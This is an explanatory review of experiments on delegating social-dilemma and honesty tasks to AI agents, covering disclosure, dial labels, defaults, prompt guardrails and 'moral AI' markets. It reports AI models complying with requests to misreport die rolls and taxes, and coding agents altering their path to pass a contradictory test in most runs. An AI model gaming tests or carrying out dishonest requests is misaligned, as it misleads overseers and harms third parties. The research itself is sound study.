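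Average effort fell from 12.6 to 10.4 hours, although Atella-Suri and Kube had expected AI to help, since a good adviser might point out that everyone does best by working hard. When they asked two AI models what to do in this game, Gemini 3 Fast recommended all 20 hours in 95 of 100 runs, while ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended none in 81 of 100. A group whose members consult different models could therefore end up with the worst result even if everyone follows the advice.

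Participants stated how much they would give for each amount the others might give. About one in eight were free-riders, who gave nothing however much the others gave, and this share was about the same whether or not others might use AI. Most gave more when others gave more, though they responded less strongly when others might use AI. They also felt less close to members who might use it, and thought the group would consider a smaller contribution appropriate.

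But participants may have given less because the rules seemed unfair, rather than because of AI itself. Those who learned that others might use AI also learned that others might have a privilege they lacked. Researchers could test this explanation by letting only some members use another aid, such as a calculator. The sample was also small, with about 80 people per group, and both drops were only just statistically significant.

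If the effect is real, it doesn't necessarily contradict Dvorak and colleagues' result. They compared people who didn't know whether their partner had delegated with people who knew a human was deciding. But even the second group had learned that ChatGPT could take part in the experiment, whereas Atella-Suri and Kube's comparison group knew that nobody was allowed to use AI. The possibility of AI use might lower cooperation throughout an experiment, and that wouldn't show up in a comparison between groups within the experiment.

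### Does disclosure help or harm cooperation?

If people cooperate less with a partner when they know a machine is deciding for her, requiring people to disclose that they have delegated could make everyone worse off. Atella-Suri and Kube cite a similar finding by Ishowo-Oloko and co-authors (2019), in which participants in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperated more with bots than with people, but no longer did so when they learned that they were playing with bots. Dvorak and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act requires transparency about AI-generated content, and argue that such rules need to come with measures that increase trust, such as independent testing.

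The harm is clearest in the stag hunt. With their payoffs, both players earn 8 if both cooperate. Suppose an agent will certainly cooperate, but the other player switches to hunting hare when she learns it is a machine. She then earns 5, and the person who delegated earns 1. The true disclosure made her wrongly doubt that the agent would cooperate, so both earned less.

However, people can also protect themselves by cooperating less. If an agent cooperates only 10% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates with it earns 1.4 on average, while one who defects earns 3.5. Hiding the agent would keep total payoffs higher only by leaving the other player open to exploitation. Secrecy may also stop working if people start to assume a machine is involved.

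Telling people that their partner is an AI agent seems to reduce cooperation less when they can see how the agent behaves. In the experiment with the Chinese students, fair agents got about as much cooperation as human partners did, whether or not the students knew that their partners were machines. The students had exchanged messages with the agents and seen the results of each round, so they could judge the agents by more than a label.

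This suggests telling people both that they are playing with an agent and what it will do. In the stag hunt, a credible statement that the agent will cooperate should reassure a self-interested partner, since her best response is to cooperate too. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, she could safely exploit an agent she knew would cooperate. Over several rounds, it would be safer to disclose that the agent starts by cooperating and then copies her previous choice, because she would know that if she defected, it would defect in the next round. Researchers could test this by telling some participants only that an agent is playing and showing others its instructions as well.

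## Which interfaces and defaults make delegated choices less selfish?

Some remedies try to change what people ask their agents to do, some try to change what agents will carry out, and some try to improve the group's overall outcome. Researchers have tested only a few of them on people who delegate.

| Remedy | What it could change | Who took part in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rules instead of a goal dial | The request | People who delegated |
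| Moral labels on the dial | The request | People who delegated |
| An adviser or coach instead of a delegate | The group outcome | People with AI tools |
| Prohibitions and clear priorities in the prompt | Compliance | AI agents |
| Generous default contributions | The request | People without agents |
| Deciding for oneself as the default | How often people delegate | Nobody, though people stated a preference |
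| Default prompts that weigh collective welfare | The agent's choices | Nobody |
| Mandatory ethics settings | The agent's choices | Nobody |

### Rules and labels

In the die-roll task, replacing the goal dial with explicit rules raised the share of honest people from about 15% to about 75%. Written instructions did about as well as rules, since only about a quarter of the people delegating in Köbis and colleagues' study used them to ask for cheating. This suggests that vagueness isn't the whole problem, because a written instruction can be as vague as a dial. One possible reason is that people writing instructions have to choose their own words, whereas the dial offered them the respectable word "profit".

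*Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues) tested whether the dial's wording or the obscurity of its effects influenced cheating more. All 788 participants used the seven-notch dial. Its ends read "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" for half of them, and "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" for the rest. Some participants in each half could also preview what the program would report at each setting.

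The preview made no significant difference, although people used it to look at more settings (7.5 on average, compared with 2.8 without it) and predicted their payoffs more accurately. The moral labels raised the share of people who chose the fully honest setting from 11% to 30%, and lowered the share who chose maximum cheating from 31% to 20%. People earned an average of 51 pence with the original labels and 46 pence with the moral ones. Honest reports would have earned 35 pence, so the moral labels removed about a third of the gain from cheating.

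People asked the program to cheat even when they knew exactly what it would do, but many were less willing to choose a setting called "cheating". Replacing one neutral label with another is not enough, since Köbis and colleagues found similar results when the ends of the dial read "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit".

The moral labels may have worked partly because people inferred from them what the experimenters considered wrong. Participants in a paid experiment can read "Maximize profit" as an invitation to do so, and they rated high settings as more permissible under that label. If this explains the effect, labels would help less where people already know that an act is dishonest, as with tax evasion.

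Labels take almost no effort to add, but a company that sells a pricing tool has little reason to call its top setting "maximize cheating". The label would often be false too, since most ways of raising profits are legal. Rules take the principal more effort. She can write one for each of the six outcomes of a die roll, but not for every message that a negotiating agent might receive. Even when people delegate by writing rules, they are less honest than when they report for themselves.

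Neither result shows that people would share more money. Terrucha and Köbis used several interfaces in their four social games, but RC Trust's summary does not compare the interfaces.

### Keeping the option to decide for oneself

Köbis and colleagues suggest that people should always be able to do a task themselves, and that this could be the default. In the written-instruction experiments, participants tried both doing the task themselves and delegating it. Afterward, 74% of participants in each of the die-roll and tax tasks said they would rather do the task themselves next time.

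This preference doesn't show that the default would reduce cheating, because the researchers did not give any group such a default. Participants also had nothing to lose by saying they would do a future task themselves. Someone with a thousand invoices to process might say this and still delegate.

The preference for doing the task oneself was also strongest among honest people, whose behaviour the default would change least. Suppose 25 of 100 people would ask a machine to cheat. If 74 people decide for themselves and the 26 who still delegate include all 25 of those people, the default prevents no cheating. This is the worst case, since most of the people who cheated also said they would rather do the task themselves.

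In the voluntary die-roll experiment, the half of participants who chose to delegate using the dial were about as dishonest as people who were required to delegate. Making delegation optional could still have reduced cheating overall. If those who declined to delegate were as honest as the control group, about 55% of everyone given the choice would have been honest, compared with 15% when delegation was compulsory. To measure the effect of the default, researchers would have to assign it at random and count everyone's choices, including those of people who didn't delegate.

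A default against delegation could also have a cost where agents help groups reach a shared target, as they seemed to in Brussels.

### Guardrails in the prompt

Köbis and colleagues tested six guardrails on requests for full cheating by placing each of three messages either in the system prompt or at the end of the user's message. The general message reminded the model that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity. The task-specific message pointed out that misreporting a die roll is dishonest. The prohibition read, "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." The researchers used similar messages for the tax task.

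The prohibition in the user's message worked best in both tasks. It multiplied the odds that a model would comply with a request to cheat by 0.008 in the die-roll task and by 0.06 in the tax task. If 95% of die-roll requests met with compliance, which is odds of 19 to 1, the prohibition would reduce that rate to about 13%. In the tax task, a compliance rate of 61% would fall to about 9%. The prohibition would therefore leave a similar amount of cheating in both tasks, even though the odds ratios are very different. These conversions are rough because the four models responded differently.

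The task-specific message in the system prompt had no detectable effect in the tax task (odds ratio 0.85, p = 0.32). In the die-roll task, any of the six guardrails mostly stopped GPT-4 from complying with requests to cheat, but the three newer models mostly kept complying unless the prohibition was in the user's message.

The most effective guardrail is also the hardest to use widely, because someone has to foresee each kind of cheating and write a ban on it. In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview with two of the researchers, Rahwan adds that users who intend to cheat are unlikely to forbid it in their own messages. A company could insert the ban automatically, as the researchers did. This would be feasible for tax software, which handles one kind of task, but a general assistant would first have to recognise which task it was doing and what would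 count as cheating in that task.

A more recent test suggests that one sentence can be enough to stop agents from cheating when the instructions are merely unclear. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), coding agents had to follow a specification and pass tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The original instructions did not say which took priority, and five models cheated to pass in 88% of their runs overall. When an added sentence clarified the priority, no model cheated in 280 runs. In 279 of them, the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict.

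But no one in that experiment asked the agents to cheat, whereas the principals in Köbis and colleagues' study did. Telling an agent that honesty comes before profit would probably help when its owner asks for a good deal without thinking about how the agent will get it, but it might not restrain the agent if its owner wants it to lie.

Guardrails against dishonesty also don't prevent selfish choices that involve no lie, such as keeping all $10 in a dictator game. To forbid this, a guardrail would have to define a fair share for each situation, and it might block reasonable requests too. Pattison and colleagues found that models already refuse many requests for help getting around rules that are unjust or absurd.

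### Adviser, coach or delegate

Another option is to have the AI advise people and leave the decision to them. *Choose Your Agent* compared three ways of using the same model. Its 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three. The players valued the colours differently, so a trade could benefit both sides. On each turn, one player proposed a trade and the other two privately accepted or declined.

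Everyone played three games, each with a different tool. The adviser recommended a move, the coach commented on the player's own plan, and the delegate made a move that the player couldn't change. Players could ignore the tool on any turn.

| Tool available to the group | Share of the maximum possible gain | Players who preferred the tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 21% |
| Adviser | 54% | 44% |
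| Coach | 56% | 15% |
| Delegate | 62% | 19% |

The delegate's advantage over having no tool was no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing several tools (p = 0.10). The groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment, so part of the difference could be due to differences between the participants.

People who didn't use the delegate may also have benefited from it. In games where it was available, players who never used it to make an offer gained 22% more than players in groups without AI. This difference was not significant after correction either (p = 0.16), and these players had chosen not to use the delegate, so they may have been better traders. But a real benefit is plausible, because the delegate proposed larger and less even trades that left the other side better off, whereas people tend to prefer cautious one-for-one swaps. With the adviser, players sent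 the recommended offer unchanged only 71% of the time.

These results are about finding trades that suit both sides, so they don't show whether delegation makes people more selfish. Players could not tell the delegate to be greedy or fair, and the researchers measured how much people gained, not how fairly they treated each other. Still, a skilled agent can apparently help other people without being told to care about them. Keeping the person in charge may have a drawback, since the most popular tool added almost nothing to the group's gains. An adviser might still reduce selfishness, because a person has to approve each selfish act, but this experiment could not test that.

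### Default contributions

A default can make generosity the easier choice without requiring it. The experiments so far tested people deciding without agents, and the results differ on how long the effect lasts.

*The limit to behavioral inertia and the power of default* (Liu and Riyanto, 2017) reports an experiment using a public goods game with the same returns as the one described at the start. Each player had 100 points per round. In the opt-out version, players took part automatically and had to give an amount of their choice unless they opted out. They gave an average of 34.9 points, compared with 27.8 when there was no default. In the opt-in version, where players gave nothing unless they chose to take part, the average was 20.4. Over the eight rounds, contributions fell in the opt-in and no-default versions, but in the opt-out version they held fairly steady after an early drop.

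If everyone gives one more point in this game, each player earns one more point, so players earned about 7 points more per round with the opt-out default. But each version had only three separate pools of players, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In a second game, where the group had to reach a target, the opt-out default slightly lowered contributions. The default may have added little there because the target already gave players a number to aim for.

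Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025), in *From self-interest to collective action*, tested defaults in a common-pool game. Four players each took between 1 and 30 tokens from a resource that recovered fully after every round. If a player takes x and the group takes X in total, she earns:

x(2.3 − 0.025X)

The group earns the most if everyone takes 11 or 12, and nothing if everyone takes 23. The researchers preset each player's choice at either 11 or 23 for five rounds, and players could change it. A control group had no default.

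| First five rounds | Average taken | Earnings if everyone took that amount |
|---|---|---|
| Default of 11 | 15.1 | 11.9 |
| No default | 15.9 | 11.3 |
| Default of 23 | 18.8 | 7.9 |

The selfish default had a much stronger effect than the prosocial one. It raised extraction for all five rounds, while the effect of the prosocial default faded after two or three. When the researchers removed the defaults for another five rounds, the three groups behaved alike. These results suggest that removing a selfish default would help more than adding a prosocial one. Montero-Porras and colleagues also cite an experiment in which groups in a collective-risk dilemma missed their target more often when the default was to give nothing.

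Defaults can also affect people who reject them. In *Nudge for (the Public) Good* (Fosgaard and Piovesan, 2015), students stated how much they would give for each average contribution by the rest of their group, from 0 to 20 points. Some received a form prefilled with zeros, and others received one prefilled with numbers that matched the others' contributions. Over 80% of the students given each form replaced the default. Entries averaged 7.9 points on the form with zeros and 9.5 on the form with matching numbers. Students who kept the default explain only part of this gap, since without them the averages would still be about 8.6 and 9.4. In ten later rounds without a default, students who had seen zeros gave about 2 points less per round than those who had seen matching numbers. Students who had seen an empty form fell in between, so it is unclear how much the matching numbers raised giving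 and how much the zeros lowered it.

These effects lasted, unlike those in the common-pool game. One possible reason is that a whole prefilled strategy gives people an idea of what is normal, whereas a preset number is just something to adjust. The wider research on nudges is a reason for caution. Montero-Porras and colleagues mention a meta-analysis that found defaults more effective than other nudges, but a later analysis found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for publication bias.

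Designers can also change what people see by default. In *Information defaults in repeated public good provision* (2022), cooperation declined more slowly when players did not automatically see what others had given. An agent could similarly hide individual contributions so that one low contribution doesn't annoy its owner. But hiding contributions would be risky in a collective-risk dilemma, where someone has to notice that the group is falling short.

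Default contributions would work with agents only if a preset program influenced owners as preset numbers influenced people. Fosgaard and Piovesan's form is promising because it closely resembles the table that Terrucha and colleagues' participants used to program their agents. The default would also have to suit the situation, since always giving generously would waste money once a group had reached its target.

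Whether the effect would last depends on how often owners revise their settings. In the common-pool game, players could reject the default every round, and they soon did. An owner who sets up an agent and leaves it alone might keep the default for much longer. If she checks her earnings and reprograms the agent, the effect could fade just as quickly. Researchers could test this by giving delegates generous, selfish or empty starting programs and varying how often their owners can change them.

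### Building the common good into the agent

A company could instead use a default prompt that tells its agents to consider everyone's welfare. Willis and colleagues suggest testing whether this would prevent the collapse they found in large groups. In their experiments, models did respond to such instructions. In a public goods game, strategies written by GPT-5.4 Mini cooperated 67% of the time under a collective instruction and 9% under a selfish one. Those written by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cooperated 39% and 14% of the time. But the researchers did not test a neutral instruction, so these gaps don't show how much a default prompt would raise cooperation above a model's usual level.

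They also did not test what happens when a collective default conflicts with what a selfish user wants. The guardrail experiments suggest that the agent would often follow the user, since most models kept cheating when the system prompt contained only a reminder to be honest.

A default strong enough to make delegated choices less selfish would raise the objection that an agent should serve its user. A tenant who pays for an assistant to negotiate her rent could reasonably object if it gave as much weight to the landlord's income as to hers, particularly if the landlord's assistant wasn't instructed to do the same. She would also have trouble noticing, because she may never learn what rent she would have gotten from an assistant that favored her interests.

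In a social dilemma, serving users and serving the group can overlap. In the public goods game from the start, each dollar given returns 50 cents to each of four players. Suppose an assistant gives $5 by default, and players without it give nothing. A lone user loses $2.50, two users break even, and if all four players use it, each gains $5. A company that serves most of a group could argue that a prosocial default is good for its users as a whole. But each user would still earn $2.50 more by switching to an assistant that gives nothing while the others keep giving.

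A mandatory setting would remove that option. Self-driving cars, for example, could let owners choose how much the car protects them at the expense of others. Suppose the most protective setting lowers an owner's yearly risk of death by 1 in a million but adds 3 in a million to other people's combined risk. Every owner has a reason to choose it, but if everyone does, each person's risk rises by 2 in a million. A law that required the same, less protective setting in every car would make everyone safer.

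But some people might refuse to buy a car that could put a stranger's safety before theirs, and keep driving a more dangerous one. The law would also impose one answer to a moral question people disagree about, and a badly chosen setting would affect every car. De Melo and colleagues' air-conditioning experiments showed that personal settings are not always selfish. No experiment discussed here compares mandatory settings with personal ones.

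AI companies combine fixed limits with settings that users can change. Ao and Wu (2026) note in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* that OpenAI and Anthropic have some rules that users can't override, while xAI's policy emphasizes user control more. A user who dislikes one company's limits can therefore try another's product. In an interview with the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Köbis warns that assistants willing to carry out questionable requests may attract more users. His own experiments support this concern, because principals who could see delegates' records preferred dishonest delegates. Willis and colleagues' simulations, in which selfish setups spread, also support it.

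Ao and Wu use a mathematical model to show how a cooperative AI product could lose its users even if it works. Players in a prisoner's dilemma choose between a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, and an unconstrained one, and each player sees which AI the other chose. Some players are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who want to cooperate if the other player does too.

Suppose that, with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, 40% of players are conditional cooperators who value mutual cooperation as much as 4 extra points. They cooperate only if they expect at least half of the others to do so. Because only 40% of players would ever cooperate, everyone defects without AI and earns 3 points.

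When the moral AI becomes available, half of the conditional cooperators adopt it. Other conditional cooperators see that these players are bound to cooperate, so they cooperate with them. Average earnings rise to about 3.5 points. But selfish players exploit the moral AI's users and earn 3.8, while those users earn only 2.6. In the model, more successful types become more common over time, so conditional cooperators dwindle. Once they fall to a quarter of the population, nobody uses the moral AI any more.

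The model leaves out reputation and repeated dealings, which could protect the moral AI's users. Ao and Wu also consider a version in which players can refuse to deal with someone after seeing which AI she uses. In one possible outcome, everyone adopts the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't, so selfish players no longer earn more than the rest. But there are other possible outcomes in which they still earn more.
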